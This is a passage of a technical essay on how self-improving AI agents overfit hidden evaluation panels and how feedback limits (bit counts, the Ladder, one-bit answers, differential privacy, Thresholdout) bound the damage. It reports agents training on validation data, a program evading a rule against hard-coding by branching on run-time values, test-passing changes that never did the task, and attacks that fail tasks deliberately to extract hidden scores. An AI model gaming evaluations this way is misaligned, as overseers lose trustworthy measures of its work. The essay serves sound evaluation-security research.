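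Only 26 of the 90 studies reported development and audit results in a form that could show a difference between them, and 22 of those 26 showed one. These 22 cases are not all failures of self-improvement, since some concern a baseline or a rejected candidate, and many of the systems still made real progress. One coding agent's accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, but it gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of task from the original 60, so the smaller gains may reflect poor transfer as well as overfitting. In a robotics study, the system repeatedly accepted changes that passed its tests but never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

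Selection partly explains the contrast with ImageNet and Kaggle. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers by label, and they could count a divergence only where the researchers had reported the necessary results. I take the census as evidence that large discrepancies are easy to find in these systems, but not as an estimate of how often they occur.

### What makes a run severe

Access to individual items appears to be the most dangerous condition. In three tasks of the stress test, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation set at its original size and changed only the agents' access and instructions. The agents still trained on the validation data, which they could not have done with scores alone. Gallego's models never saw the held-out measurements, but they knew which configurations counted towards the score and could write code for each.

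A small panel is easy to overfit, and its scores are noisy even without overfitting. With 200 items, the 95% margin for a single model fixed in advance is 9.6 points. Gallego calculates that with three measured configurations and ten rounds, the worst-case margin exceeds the score's entire range even if each round releases only one bit. By the same formula, 50 exact scores from 5,000 tasks give a margin of about 21 points, which is far too wide to certify a typical gain. Errors in ordinary use have been much smaller.

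The effect of instructions is less clear. Bertran and colleagues changed the instructions and the access together, so their experiment can't separate the two. Gallego's results show that overfitting doesn't require aggressive instructions when the measured cases are few and recognisable. Rules against gaming may not help much. One of Gallego's task descriptions forbade hard-coding configuration values, so the winning program read the value at run time and branched on it.

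A given error matters more when the real gains are small. Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions that all have a true score of 70%, and the operator keeps the best. The census includes a formula for this case. If the errors are independent, the operator will accept three or four apparent improvements on average and report a gain of about 1.5 points that is due entirely to luck. Similar models share much of their luck, and the shared part cancels when the operator compares them. The false gain falls to about 0.9 points at 85% agreement between submissions, and to about 0.4 at 97.5%.

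An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between AlexNet, an early neural network, and the best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested, which were 26 points apart on the old test. It matters much more late in a run, when real improvements are small. In one medical study in the census, gains on external benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Picking the top scorer among 50 equally good models on a panel of 5,000 tasks could produce a gain as large as the third-round one by luck alone.

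## Deciding how much each result says

An operator can't know in advance whether a run will overfit as little as the ImageNet models did or as badly as some of Gallego's programs, but can choose what each message contains, from a full record of every failed task to just a yes or no. That choice limits how far the panel score can drift from the true score, whatever the agent does with the messages.

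### Seven kinds of message

A message with M possible values carries at most log₂ M bits. A yes or no carries at most one bit. An exact count of passes out of 5,000 has 5,001 possible values, so it carries up to 12.3 bits. The table applies this to the running example, starting with the most revealing message. The row for category scores assumes ten categories of 500 tasks each.

| Message after each submission | Bits per message | Bits from 50 messages | What training can do with it | What it discloses |
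|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of failed tasks | Thousands per failed task | No practical limit | Find the cause of each failure, or train on the tasks directly | The tasks, and often their answers |
| Pass or fail on every task | 5,000 | 250,000 | See which tasks each change fixes or breaks | Which tasks are hard, and the answer to any yes/no task the agent knows |
| Scores by category | 90 | 4,484 | Direct effort to the weakest category | What the panel tests |
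| One exact score | 12.3 | 614 | Compare submissions, including very similar ones | The total, and over many submissions some of the answers |
| A score rounded to a whole point | 6.7 | 333 | Notice larger gains | The same as an exact score, but more slowly |
| One bit: better than the best so far, or not | 1 | 50 | Keep or drop a change | Whether each submission beat the best so far |
| A single result after the work ends | 0 during the work | 0 during the work | Nothing in this run | Nothing until the agent has finished |

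The bit counts are upper limits, and they grow with the logarithm of the number of possible values. Rounding to whole points therefore removes only about half of the bits, even though it merges about 50 different scores into one.

### The counting theorem

The bit counts give a limit on the overfit gap. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) credits the idea to Dwork and colleagues, who showed that an adaptive analysis stays reliable if its output can be described in few enough bits. Bertran and colleagues apply the idea to research agents.

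Suppose the agent's final model depends on the panel only through the transcript, and the transcript has at most M possible values. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the panel,

overfit gap ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

The proof needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Once everything the agent uses apart from the messages is fixed, including its development data and any random seeds, each possible transcript leads to exactly one final model. In principle, someone could run the agent M times before the operator draws the panel, feeding it a different possible transcript each time, and list the resulting models.

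That list doesn't depend on the panel, so the union bound covers it, just as it covered 50 models fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of the M panel scores misses the true score by more than ε is at most

2M·exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the limit in the theorem. The real run produces one of the M transcripts, so its final model is on the list and the limit covers it.

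The proof makes no assumption about how the agent uses the messages, so the theorem holds even for an agent trying to overfit. Each extra bit doubles M, which adds only ln 2 to the numerator. For a long transcript at 95% confidence, the margin is roughly 0.59·√(bits/n).

When calculating M, the operator has to count everything the agent receives that could vary with the panel. If the scorer also returns error messages, the possible messages multiply the number of possible transcripts. Bertran and colleagues add that the operator must set the limits on submissions and improvements before the run, because choosing them afterwards to make the margin look good invalidates the union bound. Adding noise to the scores doesn't lower M, since a noisy score can have as many possible values as an exact one, so the effect of noise needs a different analysis.

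### How large a panel each design needs

Solving the same formula for n gives the panel size that guarantees a margin ε:

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

| Messages during the run | Total bits | Margin with 5,000 tasks | Tasks for a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 exact scores | 614 | 20.7 points | 537,000 |
| 50 scores rounded to whole points | 333 | 15.3 points | 293,000 |
| 50 one-bit answers | 50 | 6.2 points | 48,000 |
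| 50 one-bit answers, stopping after 7 improvements | 24 | 4.5 points | 25,000 |
| None | 0 | 1.9 points | 4,600 |

The figure of 537,000 holds only if scores on the larger panel still have just 5,001 possible values. If the operator released exact counts from the larger panel, each message would carry more bits and the requirement would rise to about 859,000 tasks.

The cap of seven improvements comes from Bertran and colleagues. With the cap, a list of which submissions were improvements describes the whole transcript. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is no earlier model to beat. At most six of the other 49 submissions can also be improvements, which allows about 16.1 million possible transcripts, or 24 bits. If the first submission must beat an existing model, the number of transcripts rises to about 118 million, or 27 bits, and the panel needs about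 28,000 tasks.

Panels of this size can take a lot of compute to run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrites prompts for work such as contract review. In one run on 100 cases, evaluation used about 45 million tokens. Diagnosing failures, drafting changes and grading the drafts together used about 15,000. At that rate, scoring a submission on 25,000 cases would take billions of tokens. Shortening the messages narrows the margin with much less compute.

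The panel sizes in the table are large enough for any agent, but a smaller panel is sometimes enough. With the sharper bound that Bertran and colleagues use for pass/fail results, the capped design needs about 22,000 tasks for a model that passes 70% of them, and about 6,900 for one that passes 94%. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, which had a panel of 5,000 images and reached about 94% accuracy, the last interval ran from 2.5 points below the panel score to 2.0 points above it, while Hoeffding's inequality gave 4.7 points on either side.

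For exact scores, the vote among random guessers gives a lower bound on the panel size. With fifty scores, the vote gains an average of two points on a panel of about 12,700 yes/no questions, so a two-point guarantee against every agent requires a larger panel. The true requirement lies between that number and the theorem's 537,000, which is about 42 times as many.

### Measuring information instead of counting messages

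Counting gives every transcript equal weight, even those that almost never occur. But an agent that expects to hear "no improvement" learns little when it does. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews research built on this idea, which controls bias in later stages of an analysis by limiting the information from earlier ones.

The standard measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider an analyst who computes many estimates and then picks one to report. They bound the average bias by the mutual information I between the estimates and the choice. For pass/fail tasks their bound becomes

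average overfit gap ≤ √( I / (2n) )

with I in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, replace I with the mutual information between the whole panel and the final model. This quantity is never smaller, but it is often easier to calculate. If the transcript is the agent's only contact with the panel, the quantity can't exceed the transcript's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the transcript is, and the entropy can't exceed ln M.

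Suppose each of 50 one-bit answers has a 10% chance of being "improved", regardless of the earlier answers. The transcript then has an entropy of 23.4 bits instead of 50, and with 5,000 tasks the limit on the average gap falls from 5.9 points to 4.0. The limit is also small when one model is much better than the rest. The operator would choose that model with almost any panel, so the choice depends very little on which tasks the panel contains.

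Russo and Zou prove that their bound is close to exact in some cases, including choosing the best of many equally good models with independent, normally distributed errors. For the earlier example of 50 equally good submissions, the bound is 1.8 points, close to the 1.5 points that luck adds on average.

These bounds describe the average over many possible panels, but the operator usually has only one. Xu and Raginsky also prove a bound for a single run, but it requires many more tasks because it divides the information by the allowed chance of error. For 50 one-bit answers, a two-point margin and 95% confidence, it requires about 3.5 million tasks, compared with 48,000 for the counting bound. The operator would also have to know how predictable the messages are, which depends on the agent. Mutual information is therefore more useful for estimating typical inflation, while counting is more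 useful for guaranteeing the result of one run.

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to analyse the feedback given to a language model that rewrites another agent's prompts, tools and workflow. The model, called the optimizer, works for six rounds on programming tasks from GitHub. It can read everything about 110 training tasks, but for 50 validation tasks it sees only a summary of its results, not the tasks or the agent's attempts at them. The summary gives the accuracy in each round and identifies up to 30 tasks that the latest edit fixed or broke, noting whether each change held on a rerun. It also reports how often the optimizer's code raised errors and lists the most common error messages.

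The analysis compares how much information different messages can carry. With 50 tasks, an accuracy score carries at most 5.7 bits. A list of changed tasks can carry up to 79 bits, because each task may be fixed, broken or unchanged. Releasing the attempts would reveal far more. Wang and colleagues note that their bounds are informative only when the feedback is small relative to the number of tasks, which is not the case in their own experiment. For six plain accuracy scores, the bound already allows an average inflation of about 50 points, and with the lists of changed tasks it exceeds 100.

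The evidence that their system improves the agent therefore comes from 108 separate test tasks that were not used in the optimisation. The best version solved 42.3% of them, compared with 34.0% for the starting agent and 39.2% for the strongest competing method, each from a single optimisation run. All the methods received the same kind of summary, so the comparison can't show whether the list of changed tasks was useful enough to justify the bits it released. Half of the changes in validation results did not recur when the tasks were rerun, so without the reruns about half of the reported fixes and breakages would have been noise.

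### Hiding the items and hiding the subject

A cap on bits limits what the agent can learn from the results about both the hidden items and the audit distribution Q. The operator draws the panel of hidden items from Q, and the panel determines the messages. Information can't increase along such a chain, so 50 bits of messages can give the agent at most 50 bits about Q and the panel together. General lessons about Q and details of particular items use the same budget.

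This limit doesn't cover what the agent learns from the labels on the results. If the operator reports "sycophancy: 61%", the agent learns from the label alone that the panel tests sycophancy. The label would be the same whichever items the operator had drawn, so it adds nothing to M and can't widen the overfit gap. But the agent now knows which skill to practise. Task identifiers can have the same effect if they name, say, a software project.

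Whether this does harm depends on how well Q matches the operator's real goal. If Q is a fair sample of the work the agent will do, practising for it is what the operator wants. If Q stands in for something broader, the agent may improve on Q alone, as when agents imitated a named benchmark. Drawing a new panel from Q would replace any items that had leaked, but the agent would still know what kind of test to expect.

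The operator can decide separately whether to tell the agent what the test covers and how detailed a score to release. If the subject doesn't need to be secret, the operator can name the categories once in the agent's instructions and still release only a total score. In the running example, this would release 614 bits over 50 submissions, compared with 4,484 for category scores. If the subject should stay secret, even a few labelled scores reveal too much, however large the panel is.

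### What coarse answers fail to teach

The main objection to short messages is that the agent can't learn from them what to repair. Suppose an agent changes its instructions, its search tool and its rule for retrying failed steps, and the result is "no improvement". All three changes may have been useless, or two may have helped while the third did more harm than they did good. The agent can test them one at a time, but that takes three more of its 50 submissions. A transcript might have shown at once that the new rule made the agent retry forever.

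The problem is worse on hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, a pass/fail result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always "fail". Such predictable results protect the panel, but they also give the agent little to learn from.

In *CAPF*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer questions by searching for information, and rewarded it only when its final answer was correct. In a second version, the model could also submit a draft answer and receive a short comment based on the reference answer. For example, if the question was which country hosted the 2014 Winter Olympics and the draft answer was "Sochi", the comment would point out that Sochi is a city. They gave less credit to the steps before such a comment, because the model would not have this help later.

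With no comments at test time, the second version answered 48.5% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 44.7% for the version trained only on final results. The untrained model had scored 35.6%, so rewards for correct answers alone produced a gain of about nine points. The objection is right that a model learns less from coarse signals, but in this experiment it still learned a good deal from them.

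The model also became dependent on the comments for a while. Partway through training, it answered 74% of 200 training questions correctly when it could ask for comments, but it answered only 24% correctly without using them. Later it rarely asked, and its accuracy without comments rose to 51%. When the experimenters gave full credit to the steps before a comment, average benchmark accuracy was 46.1%, 2.4 points lower than in the best setting.

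### Diagnosing failures on development data

The comments in *CAPF* were about training questions, so the result supports detailed feedback in general but doesn't show that the feedback has to come from a sealed panel. An operator can give the agent full transcripts of its failures on development data but only very short messages about the panel.

Wahi describes this arrangement in the run with 100 cases. The system set aside 19 and used the other 81 for development. One language model read the failed development cases and diagnosed the cause, a second drafted a change to the prompt, and a third reviewed the draft. If a change lowered the development score, the first model also diagnosed the newly failed cases. None of the three models saw the held-out cases, and the test program extracted only the overall pass rate from them.

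The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the development cases and by 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the gains amount to nine development cases and only two held-out ones, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one case. The run shows that detailed diagnosis can work alongside a holdout that reveals almost nothing, but it is weak evidence about the size of the improvement. The smaller test sets had four to eight held-out cases, and Wahi treats those scores only as a warning of gross failure.

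Bertran and colleagues provide stronger evidence that an agent with good development data can do well with very short messages. They repeated their eight machine-learning tasks with one-bit answers instead of numerical scores. The agents did as well or slightly better on the holdout in all eight, with three runs per condition. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. An agent making many tiny adjustments might lose more from not seeing the scores.

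Development data also let the agent test a diagnosis before using a submission on it. A diagnosis can be wrong even when it is based on complete transcripts. When Wang and colleagues planted faults in recorded attempts, a language model reading the records identified the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. In their main experiments, the optimizer predicted which failed training tasks its edits would fix, and only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next run. Running draft edits on training tasks exposed many of these mistakes before submission.

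All this works only if the development data contain the same kinds of failure as the panel. If the development score keeps rising while the panel score stays flat, the agent may be solving the wrong problems, and a one-bit message doesn't show which problems are missing from the development data. The operator can collect more development tasks from the sources that supplied the panel. If the operator instead reads the failed panel tasks and writes similar ones for development, the agent gets information about the panel outside the transcript, and the theorem no longer covers the result. If there is no other way to find the problem, the operator can pick some panel tasks at random, move them permanently into the development data and score later submissions on the rest.

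## Releasing a score only when it beats the best so far

An agent that can diagnose its failures on development data often needs to learn from the panel only whether a change helped, and roughly by how much. The Ladder, the leaderboard mechanism that Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far.

### The algorithm

Before the run, the operator picks a step, η, such as 0.5 percentage points. The operator releases the first submission's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Each later submission then goes through the same procedure:

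1. Score the submission on the panel.
2. If the score exceeds the last released score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and release it.
3. Otherwise, release the old score again.

With a step of 0.5, five submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Panel score | Last released score | Gain over it | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | none | none | 70.0 |
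| 2 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 0.4 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 1.2 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 70.9 | 71.0 | −0.1 | 71.0 |
| 5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 0.3 | 71.0 |

The fifth submission has the highest score, but the agent never finds out. It also can't tell whether the fourth scored 70.9 or 30.

Because the comparison uses the rounded score, the gain a submission needs over the previous best varies between half a step and one and a half steps. The third submission scored 71.2 and appears as 71.0, so the next one needs more than 71.5, a gain of just over 0.3. Had the third scored 70.8, it would also appear as 71.0, and the next would need a gain of more than 0.7.

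### What the guarantee covers

The Ladder's guarantee is that, at every point in the run, the released score should be close to the true score of the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt call the largest difference between these two scores during the run the *leaderboard error*. The guarantee doesn't cover submissions that fail to set a record, which is how the Ladder avoids the limit of about n² queries.

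The proof counts transcripts. The released score can only rise, and every rise is at least one step, so a step of 0.5 points allows at most 200 rises after the first score, however many submissions the agent makes. A list of when the rises happened and what they released describes the whole transcript. The counting theorem then covers every model the agent could reach. Blum and Hardt prove that, after t submissions, the chance of an error larger than ε + η is at most

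exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1 )

The number of submissions enters only through a logarithm, so the operator doesn't need a tight cap on them.

A step of η adds at most η to the error, because the agent doesn't see smaller gains. A smaller step reduces this part but allows more rises, about 1/η, which widen the margin to roughly √(1/(ηn)), ignoring logarithms. The total error is smallest when the two parts are about equal, at η ≈ n^(−1/3). It is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the panel size, so halving it takes eight times as many tasks, compared with four times for a single fixed model.

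For 5,000 tasks and 50 submissions, the formula gives an error of about 18.5 points at best. Counting the transcripts directly gives a tighter result. Each transcript is a series of 50 scores that never falls, and every score is a multiple of the step.

| Step | Total bits | 95% margin | Margin plus step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 177 | 11.2 points | 11.7 points |
| 1 point | 134 | 9.8 points | 10.8 points |
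| 2 points | 96 | 8.4 points | 10.4 points |
| 5 points | 57 | 6.6 points | 11.6 points |

Releasing fifty exact scores required a margin of 20.7 points. The Ladder roughly halves that, and the size of the step makes little difference to the total over this range. The operator can therefore choose the step mainly by how small a gain the agent needs to see. With a two-point step, raising the number of submissions from 50 to 5,000 only doubles the margin, to 16.8 points.

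These figures assume a single Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the panel size needed for a given error grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. An operator who runs ten agents has the same problem if each has its own Ladder and they share what they learn. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitions would be safer with one Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead of one for each team.

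### Letting the data set the step

A suitable step can be hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that calculates the step for each submission. The operator keeps the record-holder's result on every task and computes the difference between it and the new submission's result. If s is the standard deviation of those differences across the n tasks, the operator releases the new submission's exact score only when it beats the record by more than s/√n, which is about one standard error.

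The required gain shrinks as the models become more alike. If two models agree on 85% of 5,000 tasks, as the ImageNet models did on average, the new one must gain about 0.55 points, or 27 tasks. At 97.5% agreement, it needs only 0.22 points, or 11 tasks. With that much agreement, the agent in the example would see 70.0, 70.4, 71.2, 71.2 and 71.2.

A submission no better than the record-holder would pass a threshold of one standard error about 15% of the time, and an agent with 50 submissions gets many chances to pass by luck. Blum and Hardt call this use of a significance test primarily heuristic, because the agent chooses its models adaptively and they do not correct for repeated tests. Their theorem covers only the version with a fixed step.

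Blum and Hardt tried the automatic version on Kaggle's photo-quality contest, recomputing both leaderboards for its 200 teams. The rankings barely changed. In the private top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped, and in the public top ten, the submissions in fifth to seventh place changed order. The differences at the top were mostly noise. When they compared the public leader with each of the next nine submissions on the private data, only two differed significantly from it after correction for multiple tests.

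So the Ladder can hide most scores without spoiling a ranking. But the competitors had already seen ordinary Kaggle scores when they made these submissions, so the test can't show whether they would have done as well with less feedback. Blum and Hardt left that question for a real competition.

### Why a vote among guessers gains little

The vote among random guessers needs many slightly lucky guessers. Under the Ladder, the agent can identify a lucky guesser only if that guesser sets a record, and each record makes the next one harder to set. Among 500 random guessers, about seven set a record on average, even with no step. A vote among those seven would score roughly 53% on the panel, compared with 60% when the agent sees every score. In simulations with 4,000 hidden labels, Blum and Hardt found that the automatic version's error stayed within the range expected from the luckiest of the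 random submissions.

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes how an agent that already knows how to solve some of the tasks can get a score for almost every submission. Suppose it can solve 2,000 of the 5,000 tasks and can only guess on the other 3,000. It starts by failing all 2,000 on purpose, then solves 100 more of them with each submission. This adds two points each time, which is enough for almost every new set of guesses to clear the half-point step. The agent then subtracts the points it earned on the tasks it can solve to find how well it guessed on the rest.

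The easy tasks run out after about 20 submissions. A vote based on 20 scores would add about 1.6 points to the panel score, half of what the simple vote gains from 50 exact scores. The trick matters more for the theory, because Hardt used it to prove that if a mechanism's new scores stay close to the panel scores, its leaderboard error can't shrink faster than about n^(−1/3). This limit applies to both versions of the Ladder.

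Hardt's version, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise to the comparison and to each new score, and its error shrinks as n^(−0.4). With 5,000 tasks, n^(−1/3) is 5.8 points and n^(−0.4) is 3.3, although both bounds contain constants and logarithms that make the real margins wider. Hardt conjectured that n^(−1/2), or 1.4 points, might be possible. He also showed that this would be hard to prove, because any improvement on his rate would also improve the best known methods for answering adaptive queries in general.

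### One bit instead of a score

Bertran and colleagues don't release the score at all. The agent learns only whether each submission beat the best panel score so far, which stays hidden. There is no minimum step, so one extra task is enough to count as an improvement. The run ends after a fixed number of submissions or a fixed number of improvements, whichever comes first.

The cap on improvements limits the number of possible transcripts. Because the first answer is always yes, seven improvements in 50 submissions can be arranged in about 14 million ways, compared with about 10¹⁵ for 50 unrestricted yes-or-no answers.

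For the j-th improvement in a run of at most T submissions, the number of arrangements is at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b places from a. With δ_j = 0.05/7, an equal share of the 5% chance of error, Bertran and colleagues give the j-th record-holder a margin of

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

| Improvement | Possible arrangements | Margin with 5,000 tasks |
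|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 6th | 1.9 million | 4.5 points |
| 7th | 14 million | 4.7 points |

All seven margins hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The early ones are narrower because the agent has learned less from the panel by then. An operator who doesn't need narrower early margins could count all the transcripts together, as before, and use a margin of 4.5 points throughout.

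A "yes" therefore means only that the panel score went up. To be confident that the seventh model is better than the first, the operator needs intervals that don't overlap. If the first model passed 70% of the panel, the seventh would have to pass more than 77.1%. A gate can instead test every change before accepting it. In one set of experiments in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), such a gate accepted 317 changes, none of them falsely.

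Small lucky gains also count toward the cap. The five submissions in the earlier example would get the answers yes, yes, yes, no and yes, so the agent would use four of its seven improvements to gain 1.3 points. An operator can require a minimum gain for a "yes" without weakening the bound, because this requirement doesn't add any possible transcripts.

### The experiment on eight datasets

In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents did at least as well with one-bit answers as with numerical scores on all eight datasets. The researchers also used their sharper bound to calculate margins for the five classification tasks. At the last improvement, the wider side of the interval ranged from about 1.0 point on SST-2, a film-review sentiment test with 20,000 validation items, to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10.

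They checked these intervals against a holdout set of the same size that the agents never saw. The gap between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points and fell within the interval in all five tasks. The holdout score is itself an estimate, so this checks the theory but does not directly measure the overfit gap.

In four of the five tasks, the final model was the seventh improvement, so the search ended because it reached the cap on improvements. On the fifth, SST-2, the agent found only four improvements. Three runs per condition are too few to rule out a modest loss from coarse feedback, but a large loss would probably have shown up on at least some of the eight datasets.

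### What a step prevents

The agents in the one-bit experiment were trying to build good models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) tested record-only feedback against an attacker, using archived results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacker created "routers" that sent each question to one of two real models at random. It then took a majority vote among the routers that had set records. It submitted 32,768 routers on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench.

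The attack often produced a false winner, a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 56% of 250 trials on HELM Capabilities, 61% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 76% on LiveBench, but in only 0.8% on HELM Lite. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. The attacker used only information about which routers had set records, so the attack would have worked just as well with one-bit answers.

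This result is worse than the weak vote among guessers might suggest. A router that mixes two strong models starts near the top of the ranking, so a little luck can put it first. The attacker also had far more than 50 submissions. But when Allouah and Duchi required a gain of more than 0.5 points, the rate of false winners on HELM Capabilities fell from 56% to 8.4%. They caution that a larger required gain can also block genuine improvements, which leaves the published score behind the best model's true score.

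The protection is much weaker if the operator tracks records in several categories. In a second version of the attack, the benchmark released a router's category scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good in every category and better in one. False winners appeared in 88% to 100% of trials. The rate on HELM Capabilities was still 66.8% with the same half-point step. A submission that is mediocre overall can still be the best under some weighting of the categories, so far more submissions count as records.

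Allouah and Duchi proved that if users may weight the categories in any way, the panel size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of categories. For k submissions, about log k categories are enough to require on the order of √k tasks, the same order as for scoring every submission accurately. Their Frontier Ladder, which extends the Ladder to this setting, keeps a submission's category scores only if they beat everything kept so far by a margin under some allowed weighting, and it adds noise before releasing them. The operator can avoid most of the problem by fixing one overall score before the run. Allowing comparisons on only one category at a time also helps, because the maximum number of records then grows only in proportion to the number of categories.

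### Gains the agent never sees

A step that blocks lucky gains also hides small real ones. In the earlier example, the second submission's extra 0.4 points may have been real, but the agent still saw 70.0. The loss depends on whether the agent keeps changes that leave the visible score the same. Bertran and colleagues instructed their agents to keep a change if the result improved and to revert it if the result got worse. An agent that reverts every change without a visible improvement could discard ten real gains of 0.4 points each, which would total four points if the gains add up.

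Removing the step doesn't fully solve this, because luck also raises the record. After 50 equally good submissions that agree on 97.5% of tasks, the best panel score is about 0.4 points too high. A new submission with a true gain of 0.4 points then has only about an even chance of beating it.

The agent can get around this problem by using development data to find small changes that seem to help, then submitting several together. Two real gains of 0.4 points would usually clear a half-point step together, though neither would alone. The agent can also use development data to notice a sudden collapse in performance, which the Ladder would not reveal because it would repeat the best score so far.

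## Adding noise, or drawing fresh items for each answer

The Ladder protects the panel by withholding most of the scores. An operator who wants to answer every submission can instead add random noise to each panel score or compute each score on a random draw of hidden items. Both methods work because each answer depends very little on any single item.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* showed that the same property prevents overfitting.

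Take two panels, S and S′, that differ in one item. A release mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every agent and every set E of possible transcripts,

Pr(transcript in E, given S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(transcript in E, given S′) + δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, swapping one hidden task for another makes any transcript at most about 1% more likely. A positive δ allows a small chance of a larger effect. Exact scores can't meet this condition with a small ε and δ, because a swap that changes the number of passes always changes the score.

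With n pass/fail tasks, swapping one task changes the panel score by at most 1/n. The operator can hide a change that small by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Noise of scale b gives ε = 1/(bn). With 5,000 tasks and a scale of two percentage points (b = 0.02), ε is 0.01.

### Why the agent can't overfit to such answers

Suppose the whole process that produces the agent's final model is differentially private, with δ = 0. Pick any panel item and imagine that the operator had drawn a different task in its place. The process would then never have used the original item, so the resulting model's average chance of passing it would equal its average true score. By the definition, the real model's chance of passing the item is at most e^ε times higher. The same holds for every item on the panel, so

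average panel score ≤ e^ε × average true score

If ε is 0.02 for the whole run and the average true score is 70%, the average panel score is at most 71.4%. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) credit this observation to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

The observation concerns averages, but an operator usually wants a guarantee for a single run. Jung and colleagues prove one with a thought experiment. After the run, someone redraws the panel at random from all the panels that could have produced this transcript, in proportion to their probability. The redrawn panel and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the original panel and the transcript, so the mechanism's answers must also be close to the scores on the redrawn panel. The answers must therefore be close to the average score over all those possible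 panels. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the true score, and adding the bounds on these two differences gives the margin of error for the answers.

The protection also holds whatever the agent does with the answers afterwards, including taking a vote. With Laplace noise of scale two points, the vote among 500 random guessers gains about 3.4 points on 5,000 tasks, compared with 10 points when the scores are exact.

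### How the loss adds up

Smith describes differential privacy as modular, meaning that an operator can analyse each answer separately and then combine the analyses, even when the agent chooses each submission after seeing the earlier answers. According to Dwork and colleagues, older measures of stability lacked this property, so several stable steps could form an unstable procedure.

The simplest rule for combining answers is to add the ε values, so k answers cost kε. A sharper rule accepts an extra failure probability δ′ and gives a total of

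√(2k·ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε·(e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.01 per answer and δ′ = one in a million, the total ε for 50 answers is 0.50 under the simple rule and 0.38 under the sharper one. For 500 answers, the totals are 5.0 and 1.2. The sharper total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers because the agent's small gains in information partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk.

### Thresholdout: charging only for disagreement

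Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to spend this allowance only when the agent has overfitted its visible data. The operator sets a threshold, such as four points, and a budget of disagreements. The operator adds noise to the threshold, then handles each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the visible data and on the panel.
2. Check whether the two scores differ by more than the noisy threshold plus a fresh amount of noise.
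3. If they don't, return the visible score.
4. If they do, return the panel score with noise added, take one from the budget, and draw new noise for the threshold.

When the budget reaches zero, the operator stops answering.

Suppose a submission scores 72.0 on the visible data and 70.6 on the panel. The agent sees 72.0, which it could have computed itself, so it learns only that the two scores roughly agree. A later submission scores 83.0 on the visible data and 71.2 on the panel. This time the agent sees 71.2 plus noise, and the operator deducts from the budget. The operator also adds noise to the threshold, because otherwise a single hidden item could decide whether the scores agree.

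The total ε is at most 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the scale of the noise on released panel scores, and n is the number of tasks. With a budget of 10, a noise scale of one percentage point (σ = 0.01) and 5,000 tasks, the bound is 0.4, however many submissions the agent makes.

The budget lasts only if the visible score is usually close to the true score. An agent that trains on its development data may score 95% on that data and 70% on the panel, which would use up the budget quickly. Dwork and colleagues note that any other estimate can replace the visible score, so the operator could use the agent's score on development tasks it keeps out of training. A one-sided version deducts from the budget only when the visible score is too high.

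### The experiment on data without signal

To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. They split the records equally into a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction, and by at least one standard deviation, in both sets. The analyst then combined the 500 of these attributes with the strongest correlations in the training set in a vote.

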